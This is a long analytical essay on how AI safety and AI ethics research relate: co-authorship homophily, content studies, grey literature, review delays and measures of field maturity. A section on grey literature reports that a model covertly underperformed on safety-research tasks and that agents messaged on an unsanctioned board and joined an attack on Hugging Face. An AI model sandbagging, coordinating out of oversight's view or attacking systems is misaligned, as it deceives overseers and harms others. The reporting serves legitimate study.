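Homophily is people's tendency to form links with others like themselves. Roytburg and Miller measured it as the share of co-author links that join two people in the same group. They excluded everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors in the network.

Suppose A, B and C work on safety, and D, E and F work on ethics. A, B and C have all written with one another, C has written with D, D with E, and E with F. Five of the six links are within a group, so homophily is 83%. Of the four links that involve a safety researcher, three are within safety (75%). Of the three that involve an ethics researcher, two are within ethics (67%). The overall figure is higher than either group's figure because the link between C and D lowers both groups' figures but is counted only once in the overall total.

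The real figures happen to be very similar, at 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics.

Some links would fall within groups by chance, and Roytburg and Miller used two tests to allow for this. The first keeps the links and shuffles the labels. There are 20 ways to label three of the six people as safety and the other three as ethics, and on average 40% of the links end up within a group. Only two of the 20 ways put as many links within groups as the original, so a result this high would occur by chance one time in ten. The second test keeps the labels and each person's number of links but swaps partners at random. For example, A–B and D–E might become A–D and B–E, which would reduce homophily to 50%.

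Such tests can change a conclusion. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), which covers computer scientists in general, did not confirm the gender homophily that some earlier studies had found among men. One suggested reason is that measuring homophily properly requires controlling for network structure.

Roytburg and Miller used 1,000 random versions for each test and found that chance very rarely produced homophily as high as 83.1%. Their percentages imply that random mixing would give about 51%.

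Authors are labelled by their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so they are more likely than strangers to get the same label even if nobody prefers to work with their own group. Neither test accounts for this. Suppose two people have written three papers each, one of them together, and every paper is equally likely to be about safety or ethics. If each person's group is the subject of most of their papers, the two will be in the same group 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for strangers. If they share two of the three papers, the figure is 75%. A fairer test would be to shuffle the labels of the papers and then work out each author's group again. Some of the gap between 51% and 83% would probably disappear, though it's hard to guess how much.

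### Where did the mixed authors go?

In the six-person network, at least one of C and D must be mixed. A pure safety author writes only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author writes only pure ethics papers, so the two can never share a paper. If C is mixed, homophily depends on how the analyst treats C.

| Treatment of C | Links counted | Links within a group | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put in safety | 6 | 5 | 83% |
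| Put in ethics | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Put in a separate mixed group | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Left out | 3 | 3 | 100% |

Roytburg and Miller don't say which treatment they used, but their results narrow down the options. Leaving out the mixed authors would have given 100%, not 83.1%. They describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but this can't be right because no link would then count against both groups, so the overall figure could not be higher than both groups' own figures, as it is.

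The three percentages fit a network with only two groups, in which 46.9% of links are within safety, 36.2% are within ethics and 16.9% run between them. The mixed authors were therefore almost certainly assigned to one group or the other, presumably the one with more of their keywords.

The 83.1% means that about four in five links join people who lean towards the same subject, though many of those people have also published on the other one. Treating mixed authors as a third group would give a different number, which nobody can calculate from the published percentages. Roytburg and Miller have released their code and data, so someone could calculate the result for each way of classifying mixed authors.

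They also built a network that links two papers if they share an author. Homophily is lower in this network, at 71.2%. Of the links that involve a safety paper, 53.5% connect it to an ethics paper, so safety research doesn't look isolated by this measure.

### How much depends on a few people?

According to the study's abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The detailed results show that the 5% are actually authors, the roughly 228 people with the most co-authors. Each connection is a shortest path, meaning the shortest chain of co-authors between someone in one group and someone in the other. In the six-person network, the shortest path from A to F runs through C, D and E.

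These 228 or so people are on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The figure is 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled and 77.0% when the links are rewired, so most of the concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. A few people have very many co-authors, and short paths between any two groups tend to run through them.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connections are fragile, because they decay far faster than in the random networks when the best-connected authors are removed. But their figures show slower decay in the real network. After 200 removals, the share of paths through the top 5% falls by 37 percentage points in the real network, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. The homophily figures are better evidence of fragility, since they rise from 83.1% to 90.7% when the 400 best-connected authors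 are removed.

The distance between the groups is modest. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs are connected within five steps, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be connected to a given safety researcher than to a given ethics researcher at that distance. At seven steps, safety–ethics pairs no longer differ statistically significantly from the average for pairs within a group.

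### What each field writes about

Co-authorship can't show whether people study the same problems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the content of 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are the proceedings of AIES and FAccT since 2018. The safety papers are the 383 from their earlier review, "AI Safety for Everyone", and 1,397 more from 35 organisations and some individual researchers, up to July 2025. A paper's field therefore depends on where it appeared or who produced it, so a FAccT paper about controlling a superintelligence would count as ethics.

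Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that only the ethics papers use words for racial disparity, injustice and facial recognition to any extent, and only the safety papers use words for catastrophic risks and backdoor attacks. When they labelled each paper's risks, the most common ethics label was bias in automated decisions, which they used 843 times. The most common safety label was suboptimal modelling choices, which they used 282 times. They used the label for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more and more capable, 37 times.

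They also found many shared problems, though the two fields usually approach them differently.

| Shared problem | Usual concern in ethics | Usual concern in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque systems | Whether people can understand and challenge a decision about them | Understanding, monitoring and controlling what happens inside a model |
| Poor benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Weak performance, misuse and uncontrollable abilities |
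| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability throughout a system's life |
| Undocumented training data | Where the data came from, copyright and abusive content | Effects on abilities, and what the model memorises |
| Conditions that change after training | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |
| Human values | Eliciting the values of different people | Learning values from demonstrations or feedback |

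The two sets of papers have also grown more similar in wording, mainly because the safety papers have moved closer to the ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of this may come from AI writing tools, which make all scientific prose more alike.

### What does "disengagement" measure?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then had a language model give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measured how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions or the tensions between the two fields, and the integration score measured how far it brings the concerns of both together. Scores below 3 counted as low. The results below exclude 19 papers with no full text online.

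| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 95.4% of papers | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers |
| High engagement | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

The name "disengagement" is misleading. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields, but the model's instructions give the lowest engagement score to any paper that never addresses the other field. That includes papers with no reason to address it, such as a study of the inner workings of a language model that doesn't mention racial justice. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

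Even papers that use ideas from both fields can fall into this category. Under the scoring instructions, an ethics paper about training models on human feedback gets the lowest engagement score unless it discusses safety researchers' positions. A technical paper that combines a fairness measure with a robustness method gets a low integration score unless it treats the two as concerns of different fields and connects them. The 95.4% is best read as the share of papers that neither substantially discuss the relationship between safety and ethics nor try to join their concerns. A useful comparison would be the same figure for two neighbouring fields whose researchers get along well, which might not be much lower.

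"Radical confrontation" has a similar problem. It sounds like an attempt to discredit the other side, but a careful critique that rejects the other field's approach would also score high on engagement and low on integration. Even with such critiques included, only 32 papers (0.9%) are in this group. Most are ethics papers, some of which argue that worries about losing control assume abilities that real systems often lack. Safety papers are more likely to be conciliatory, with 38 bridging and six confronting, compared with 21 and 26 ethics papers.

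To check the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh judged all 172 papers that it had first put in one of the three small categories and 100 random papers from the large one. Their agreement with the model was weak at first, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own judgement if the reasons convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62 and left 163 papers in the small categories. They call this an independent check, but only the first round was independent.

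The 100 random papers are also a small sample of more than 3,300. Even if the model had been right about all 100, it could plausibly have been wrong about 3% of the rest, or roughly 100 papers. That would hardly change the 95.4% figure, but it could increase the three small categories by more than half. Comparisons between those categories, such as whether bridging is more common than confrontation, are therefore much less reliable than the main result.

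### Is the separation a problem?

The two studies suggest that the fields are less divided than the word "schism" implies. Researchers write mostly with others who lean toward the same field, and very few papers discuss how the fields relate. But many individuals have published papers using the terms of both fields, and the fields share several problems. Someone can write a fairness paper one year and a robustness paper the next without ever comparing the two fields. A commentary reposted by the website OODA Loop rejects the word "schism" as ahistorical.

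The separation is arguably an ordinary division of labour. Tracing the circuits inside a neural network and running workshops with people affected by an algorithm take different skills, and most projects need only one set. Separate communities can also criticise each other more freely. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour more bridging between the two communities, accept that some disagreements reflect real differences in values that a healthy field should keep, and that bridging might sometimes weaken efforts to govern AI.

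The two fields will find it harder to divide the work amicably if they compete for money and attention. Critics of AI safety argue that work on speculative future disasters draws resources away from people whom AI already harms. Some engineers complain that ethicists' recommendations are too vague to build into a system. Häggström's chapter *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) argues that the perceived conflict rests mostly on misunderstandings, and that the two fields would do better to unite against people who want to accelerate AI. Few papers are confrontational, which fits this view, but papers may understate the conflict because they are more polite than social media.

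The argument against separating the two fields is that some problems need both kinds of expertise. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups. A safety team that measured only toxicity would count such a method as a success. They also found no work on robustness to attacks among the 59 bridging papers, although about a fifth of the disengaged papers deal with it. The bridging papers concentrate on human values instead, so they may leave technical conflicts between safeguards largely unexamined. But the toxicity problem is known because somebody studied it, and neither research team measured how many such problems go unnoticed.

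Roytburg and Miller, whose study appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, add that the divide spreads into policy. As an example, they say the January 2025 International AI Safety Report largely neglected bias and fairness, but that edition did cover bias. Only the 2026 edition omitted it, deliberately leaving the topic to other assessments.

Roytburg and Miller recommend shared benchmarks, such as a test that requires a model to both resist malicious prompts and treat groups fairly. Such a test would reveal conflicts between the two aims even if the people running it were not co-authors. They also propose conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. This requirement would automatically reduce homophily, the tendency of researchers to co-author with others in their own field, so a drop in homophily would not show that the research had improved.

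The most plausible gap that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identify is in the safety of many AI systems acting together. Safety researchers worry that systems that are safe alone may be dangerous together, and ethics researchers worry that systems built from the same components will fail in the same way. Only six of the 163 papers outside the disengagement category address this topic. But multi-agent safety is also neglected within AI safety, so the divide between safety and ethics may not explain the gap.

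## What do reviews miss when they leave out preprints, reports and forum posts?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared safety papers with ethics papers, and 78% of the safety papers were not in their earlier review, which relied mostly on database searches. This is partly because the later collection covers another 20 months, but someone who searched only those databases would still have seen a much smaller field.

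Some of the added papers had presumably passed peer review. Others would count as grey literature, which is work that appears outside journals, academic books and refereed conferences, such as preprints, company reports and forum posts. A text can move out of this category, since a preprint may become a conference paper within months.

The available figures on how much of the field is grey literature measure different things. Peer-reviewed articles made up about a third of the documents in *The AI risk repository* and less than a third of the references in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey. *Unintentional AI safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research. Regular users of the Alignment Forum may have been more likely to answer, but a review that left out its posts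 would still miss the main place where many of these researchers share their work.

### A map from 2022

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) is the most direct attempt to map this work. Kirchner and colleagues wanted to help newcomers, who found the field hard to survey because its researchers spread their ideas across many media to save time. They collected their forum data on 21 March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, so their results describe an earlier state of the field.

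*A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a shorter version of the study, lists arXiv and the Alignment Forum as the two largest sources that did not duplicate each other. Posts on the forum had increased rapidly since 2012. A few researchers wrote many of the articles, while most wrote only one or two. The number of arXiv papers seemed to fall in the latest years, but the team traced this to a fault in their data and corrected it before releasing the dataset.

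Software then sorted the articles into five clusters by the similarity of their text, and the team named each cluster. One covered aligning agents, which are systems that act in an environment, and another covered aligning tools such as language models, which turn an input into an output. The other three covered the conceptual foundations of alignment, human values and how a system might learn them, and AI governance.

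Kirchner and colleagues also found that these subfields communicate in different ways, so leaving out the forum removes a larger share of the research in some than in others. For anyone looking for gaps, this matters more than the growth in posts, because a subject whose researchers mostly write posts will look neglected in a journal search even if it is active.

Later reviews by Delaney and colleagues and by Arb Research partly overlap with the 2022 study. Neither used its sources, so they can't show how the balance of research between forums, preprint servers and company websites has changed since.

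### Findings that a journal search would miss

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% on matching tasks presented as capabilities research. OpenAI said the model often did not reveal that it was holding back. The company published this on its Alignment Research Blog, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

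In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They also found that about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The report appeared on the websites of METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation.

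In July 2026, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* on its website. The post describes failures that the company's tests before release had not captured, and that it noticed when staff began using a model built for long tasks.

METR lists eight assessments of companies' models or safety measures between March and early November 2026: four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, two attempts to defeat internal monitoring systems and two summaries of tests on new models. All eight are posts on METR's website. The list omits the Hugging Face investigation, so a reviewer who read every one of METR's updates could still miss it.

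### How old is a review when it appears?

After they finish searching, reviewers need time to screen and read what they found and to write the review. The table compares three reviews in academic journals with two works published elsewhere.

| Work | Evidence collected up to | First public version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 1 November 2023 | February 2025, as a preprint | 15 months |
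| McLean and colleagues | 26 August 2020 | August 2021 | 12 months |
| Jehn and colleagues | July 2024 | July 2025 | 12 months |
| Kirchner and colleagues | 21 March 2022 (forum data) | 6 June 2022, as a preprint | 11 weeks |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | End of November 2025 | February 2026 | 2 to 3 months |

Journal reviews face two delays, and this gap is the second. The first comes before a search can find a study, which has to be written, refereed and indexed. Grey literature shortens that first delay considerably. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI first noticed Astra's underperformance on 20 August 2026, and it published its results 11 weeks later. Wijk and colleagues published six weeks after the last day they investigated. Including such documents would not shorten the second delay, because a review that takes a year to write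 would still be a year old when it appears.

AI now changes a lot in a year. In November 2026, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. At that rate, a gap of 15 months corresponds to almost two and a half years of earlier progress. METR's range is 1.5 to 2.8 times, so 12 months could equal anything from 18 months to nearly three years of earlier progress. The estimate covers one company and relies on benchmark scores, so it is only a rough guide to how fast a review goes out of date.

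The literature is also growing quickly. The count of safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences was 585 for 2019 to 2024 and 744 for 2025 alone. A review that covered all of these papers up to the end of 2024 and came out a year later would have included only 44% of the total.

Some findings stay valid for much longer than others. A new AI model does not invalidate the logic of Barrett and Baum's fault trees, for example. But claims about what current systems can do, or which safeguards they can get around, may be out of date before peer review begins.

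### What companies hold back

Even a reviewer who searched every website would find only what organisations choose to release. METR spent about 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to internal data and staff, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a few cases, Anthropic had declined to give METR relevant information because it was too sensitive.

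Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat reprints in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a reasonable safety argument, but outsiders can't judge it without seeing what Anthropic removed. If METR is right about which parts were strongest, a reviewer who assessed only the public version would underrate the case.

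OpenAI also set terms for the Hugging Face investigation. It could redact any non-public information, and it let the investigators quote only 30 snippets from the agents' chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out as it works). The private version had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state at the front that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Reviewers can record this statement alongside the finding.

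The terms also limited what the investigation could cover. Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary that it excluded the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards during training since May, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day, covering events before and after the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore relies on OpenAI's account for events outside the roughly one week that the investigation covered.

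### Research in Chinese

Reviews also miss some public work because of its language. McLean and colleagues and ETO both applied language rules that exclude papers written entirely in Chinese, so their results can't show how many of these papers exist.

Searching Chinese databases with translated terms would help, but the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A search for "AI safety" in Chinese will therefore also return much work on protecting computer systems, and reviewers would need to read Chinese well enough to separate the two.

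### The case for keeping the filter

A journal editor can refuse to publish a paper until its authors fix a weak argument, but nobody outside a company has that power over the company's reports. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from February and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, the wording of its questions and how finely they distinguished between answers, all of which referees could have questioned before publication.

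But the criticism is also grey literature. METR published it openly, whereas many journals keep referees' reports confidential. A review that excluded everything outside journals would miss both the weak report and the best available critique of it.

METR could also see more than a journal's readers would. For the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR a list of the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring, none of which were public. Readers of an academic paper would expect to find the survey questions in an appendix.

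Outside investigators have to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted computing credits and used roughly $400,000 worth. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Anonymous referees have less reason to worry about the goodwill of the people they review, but few get the access that Wijk and colleagues had when they examined about 1,300 transcripts of the events.

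The investigation still had weaknesses despite this access. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A good journal might have asked for people to check more of the analysis, but its review would also have delayed the findings during an incident that other companies needed to learn from.

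Forum readers provide another kind of scrutiny. Under the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents. In another comment, a reader asked for the name of an agent that had refused to join the attack, so that people could honour it. Comments can be quick and perceptive, but their quality varies, and authors don't have to answer them.

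Grey literature is also easy to count twice. The alignment map by Kirchner and colleagues exists as a preprint and as a shorter forum post with a completely different title, so a program that matches titles would treat them as two studies. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, Greenblatt's short summary has the same title as the full report, which is on both METR's and Redwood Research's websites. A program might correctly merge these versions, but keep the summary and discard the report that explains the methods.

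Selection can be just as informal. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a forum post that indexes current research programmes, warns that even a list of links is "plenty subjective". It puts each piece of work in one conceptual group, although many projects could fit several. Such a list is useful for finding unfamiliar work, but a count of its entries may be misleading.

These are good reasons to treat grey literature with care, but they don't justify excluding all of it. Bareis and colleagues found bold, poorly supported claims in peer-reviewed papers too. A reviewer could include both kinds and record, for each document, who wrote it, who checked it and who was able to remove material. Separate totals for refereed and unrefereed work would let readers choose which to use. This takes more work than limiting a database search to refereed papers, and small teams may reasonably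 decide that they don't have time for it.

### The International AI Safety Report as a review

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert synthesis by Bengio and colleagues, draws on scientific, technical and economic evidence, including companies' own publications. It marks citations of company documents, such as those for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, with an asterisk. The report is a government publication, so a review limited to journals would leave it out.

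More than 30 people wrote it. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, representatives of industry and civil society, and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers considered the comments but kept full control over the text.

This process can catch omissions that a keyword search would not. For example, the panel includes a nominee from China, and two of the senior advisers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They are well placed to point out Chinese research that an English search misses, if they notice it is missing.

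The report's selection of sources is much less transparent than a systematic review's. It describes the people involved and the rounds of comment, but doesn't name databases, search terms or rules for including a study. McLean and colleagues printed their search string, so readers can see that it lacks "superintelligence" as a separate term. If an expert synthesis missed a similar body of work, readers would have no comparable way to find out why.

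Eighteen companies are named among the report's industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose models the report assesses. Consulting them makes sense because they know things that outsiders don't. But the published account of the review process doesn't list the changes they requested, so readers have to trust that the writers were independent.

Reviewers can publish their selection rules and still search broadly. *The AI risk repository* published its criteria and also took recommendations from experts, though its narrow question made this easier. Writing explicit selection rules for everything in the International AI Safety Report, from cyberattacks to the labour market, would be a much larger job.

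### Reviews that don't stop

A living review is a systematic review whose authors repeat the same search on a schedule, perhaps every month, screen the new results and revise their findings if necessary. The method suits questions where decisions are urgent, the evidence is uncertain and new studies appear often. The 2020 search for research on AGI risk, by contrast, is now more than six years old.

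Shackelford and colleagues brought part of this method to the field in 2020 with a living bibliography called The Existential Risk Research Assessment. Volunteers read titles and abstracts and marked those relevant to existential or global catastrophic risk. A machine-learning model trained on their answers then predicted which new publications were worth including. In the first ten months, 51 people screened 10,001 abstracts.

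A bibliography of this kind only lists publications, so someone still has to read them, judge their quality and combine their results. The model also learns from the volunteers, so it will probably miss subjects they tend to overlook. Monthly updates will add grey literature only if the search covers it. Kirchner and colleagues found that a classifier trained on their collection could identify relevant articles they had not included. This suggests that machine screening could also work for grey literature, even though it is less orderly.

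The International AI Safety Report has moved some way towards continuous updating by publishing shorter "Key Updates" between its annual editions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) introduced the first in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explaining that a yearly report could not keep up. Between January and August 2025, the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete half the time had grown from about 40 minutes to more than two hours. The updates are still separate publications by a panel of writers, without a fixed search that anyone could rerun.

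A continuously updated review needs money and staff for as long as it runs. If the team improves its search, it must either recount earlier years or break the trend, as happened with ETO's national figures. Web pages may also change after a reviewer has read them. METR revised its assessment of Anthropic's February report after receiving more evidence, so anyone citing the assessment has to specify which version they used. Reviewers who include such documents should save a copy of each one and record the date they read it.

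## What can counts of papers show about the field's maturity?

Researchers who assess the maturity of a field seldom define the word. For *Assessing the maturity of a research area* (2016), Keathley-Herring, Van Aken and colleagues searched academic databases in 2014 for such assessments in any discipline and kept 123 publications. Only one explicitly defined maturity, as the extent to which a field has built "a cumulative knowledge base". Most of the others assumed that readers knew what maturity meant or used a looser idea of development.

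Keathley-Herring and colleagues therefore wrote their own definition, in which a mature field has a well-documented and accessible literature, a distinct community that agrees on that literature, and a boundary with other fields. Its knowledge holds up across different methods and settings, researchers in other fields cite it, and people outside academia use it. Researchers in a field usually begin with exploratory and conceptual work, then develop frameworks that people can test, and later settle on best practices and consistent terms. The pace varies between fields.

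The team sorted the criteria it found into nine dimensions, with 24 criteria in total. It marked which measures an assessor can take from the papers and which need outside information, such as information about degree courses, funding programmes and professional training. A program can take some measures from the papers, such as the number of authors and journals, but a person has to read the papers to judge whether authors use terms consistently. The 24 criteria do not include replication, although it is an obvious way to check whether results are reliable.

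| Criterion | What a count can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Whether yearly output is speeding up or slowing down | Why |
| Stable venues | How papers are spread over journals and conferences | Whether specialists trust those venues |
| Shared terms | Which words are common | Whether authors mean the same thing by them |
| Standard methods | How many papers name a method | Whether researchers apply it in the same way |
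| Replication | How many papers call themselves replications | Whether the check was independent and the result held |
| Cumulative results | Whether later papers cite earlier ones | Whether they use, correct or merely mention them |

Even easy counts, such as the share of authors with more than one paper, need interpretation. In a trial on engineering management, Keathley-Herring and colleagues found that 83 of 451 authors (18%) had published more than once in the journal they studied. They took this core of regular authors, together with a steady supply of new ones, as a sign of a fairly well-developed field. The share was 22% in Roytburg and Miller's set of AI safety and ethics papers, so by that standard those fields are at least as developed. But we would also expect a small core of regular authors in a young subject that few people have taken up.

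### Can a growth curve show maturity?

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, observed in 1963 that the number of scientific journals "tends to double within a period of 10 to 15 years", or grow by about 5 to 7% a year. According to Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth*, this had been true since the early eighteenth century. Price knew that it could not continue forever. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books pointed out at the time that, if growth continued at its current rate, the United States would have two scientists for every man, woman and child within a century.

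Price therefore expected growth to follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Output grows almost exponentially at first, then more slowly as it approaches a limit set by the available people and money. If fields mature this way, an assessor could estimate a field's maturity from its position on the curve. *A Bibliometric Method for Assessing Technological Maturity* applies this idea to 3D printing and related technologies, assuming that papers and patents on a mature technology follow an S-curve, while news coverage follows a hype cycle.

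The early part of the curve looks much the same whatever the limit is. In the simplest version, the growth rate is *r*(1 − *N*/*K*), where *r* is the growth rate without a limit, *N* is the current yearly output and *K* is the limit. Suppose *r* is 30% a year.

| Papers per year | Growth if the limit is 1,000 | Growth if the limit is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.7% | 29.97% |
| 100 | 27% | 29.7% |
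| 500 | 15% | 28.5% |

At 100 papers a year, the two growth rates differ by less than three percentage points, which normal yearly variation would easily hide. The difference becomes obvious only when the smaller field is halfway to its limit.

Research on the dangers of advanced AI shows no sign of levelling off. The literature that Jehn and colleagues mapped, which covers all global catastrophic risks, grew by about 23% a year, and safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences have grown much faster. On Price's account, this means the field is still at an early stage. However, his prediction that growth eventually levels off has not fitted science as a whole well. Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim found that scientific publications were still growing exponentially, according to an excerpt on Digital Scholarship. *Growth rates of modern science* (2020) allows for different growth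 rates in different periods instead of assuming a single curve. If even old sciences keep growing, continued growth is weak evidence that a field is immature.

AI research topics also tend to grow suddenly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examined 80,814 papers from five leading conferences and found that major topics often stay marginal for years, then surge within one to three years. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Over the same period, safety papers at three of those conferences rose from 48 to 744. Both increases are about 16-fold. Safety therefore appears to have grown like other fashionable AI topics, and the speed of its growth alone is weak evidence of how settled its knowledge is.

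Past growth doesn't reliably predict future growth either. Khanbayov and Kurban used four signs in the publication data to predict which topics would surge. Only 27% of the topics they flagged surged, though this was twice the rate for topics in general.

### Venues, terms, methods and results

Judged by journals, the field does poorly on stable venues, since Jehn and colleagues found none that serves research on existential risk as a whole. Technical safety work does better because it appears regularly at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which are as established as any venues in AI, though they are not devoted to safety.

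The field is clearly weak on shared terms. For example, official definitions of "loss of control" conflict. It is also weak on standard methods, at least in the older work on AGI. Five of the 16 articles that McLean and colleagues reviewed used a formal model, and they used five different kinds. Such variety is normal when researchers are still finding out which methods work, but it makes results hard to compare.

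The best example of cumulative results is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began as a safety technique and became a standard way to train chatbots. Companies use it, so it also meets the last part of the definition of maturity. But once a safety technique becomes standard, papers about it can drop out of counts of safety papers, which makes the field look smaller.

These results come from both technical and philosophical research. Keathley-Herring and colleagues warn that some criteria don't suit every field, and give the example of collaboration, which matters less in the humanities because scholars there usually write alone. Similarly, a philosophical argument about extinction is not immature just because it contains no experiment. Assessing the technical and philosophical work separately would be more useful than giving the whole field one grade.

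### Ten papers, one coder

Replication is the criterion with the least evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) examines it along with other research practices. Navaie argues that safety research needs stricter standards than most AI research because it has to establish that rare disasters will not happen. A success rate of 99.9% is excellent for many purposes, but a safety researcher has to care most about the 0.1% of cases that fail.

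Navaie chose five practices that a reader can look for in a paper, and coded a pilot sample of ten papers for them. Four of the papers were about reinforcement learning from human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about interpretability and one about robustness.

| Practice | Papers with it | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial testing | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
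| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Statement of remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

Of the ten papers, only the four on red-teaming and robustness included worst-case testing, which is their subject. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Navaie concludes from the upper limit of 28% that the practice "cannot be common" in alignment research.

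That limit comes from the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a share from a small sample. The interval contains every true share *p* that would put the observed share within 1.96 standard errors. For *n* papers, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When the observed share is zero, the highest value of *p* in the interval satisfies

*p* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Squaring both sides and dividing by *p* gives *p* = 3.84(1 − *p*)/*n*, so *p* = 3.84/(*n* + 3.84). For ten papers, this is 3.84/13.84, or about 27.8%.

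So the result is compatible with more than a quarter of papers having independent verification. If one paper in five had it, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). That rate would be very different from none, even if readers disagree about whether to call it "common".

The interval also accounts only for chance in which papers were sampled. It assumes that the sample was random and the coding correct. Because only one person coded the papers, nobody can tell how often another coder would have disagreed. If Navaie had recognised only half of the papers with independent verification, the upper limit would double to about 55%.

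A more basic problem is that the verification marker can miss later replications. Other teams usually replicate a study after it appears, so the original paper can't cite their work, and a paper that five groups later confirmed could still score zero. The pilot is therefore better evidence about whether authors arrange outside checks before publication than about whether anyone ever repeats their work.

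In a separate exercise, Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of eight proposed principles, mainly to see whether the scoring system was usable. A second person scored three of the papers, and the two agreed on 83% of the scores. Navaie writes that independent verification scores near zero in every group of papers, but the published averages for the four groups are 0.75, 0, 1 and 1. A score of 1 means strong internal checks without a documented outside one, so outside verification still appears rare. Where the pilot and this exercise agree, they strengthen each other, as Navaie says, but only a little, because the same person chose the measures and did most of the scoring for both.

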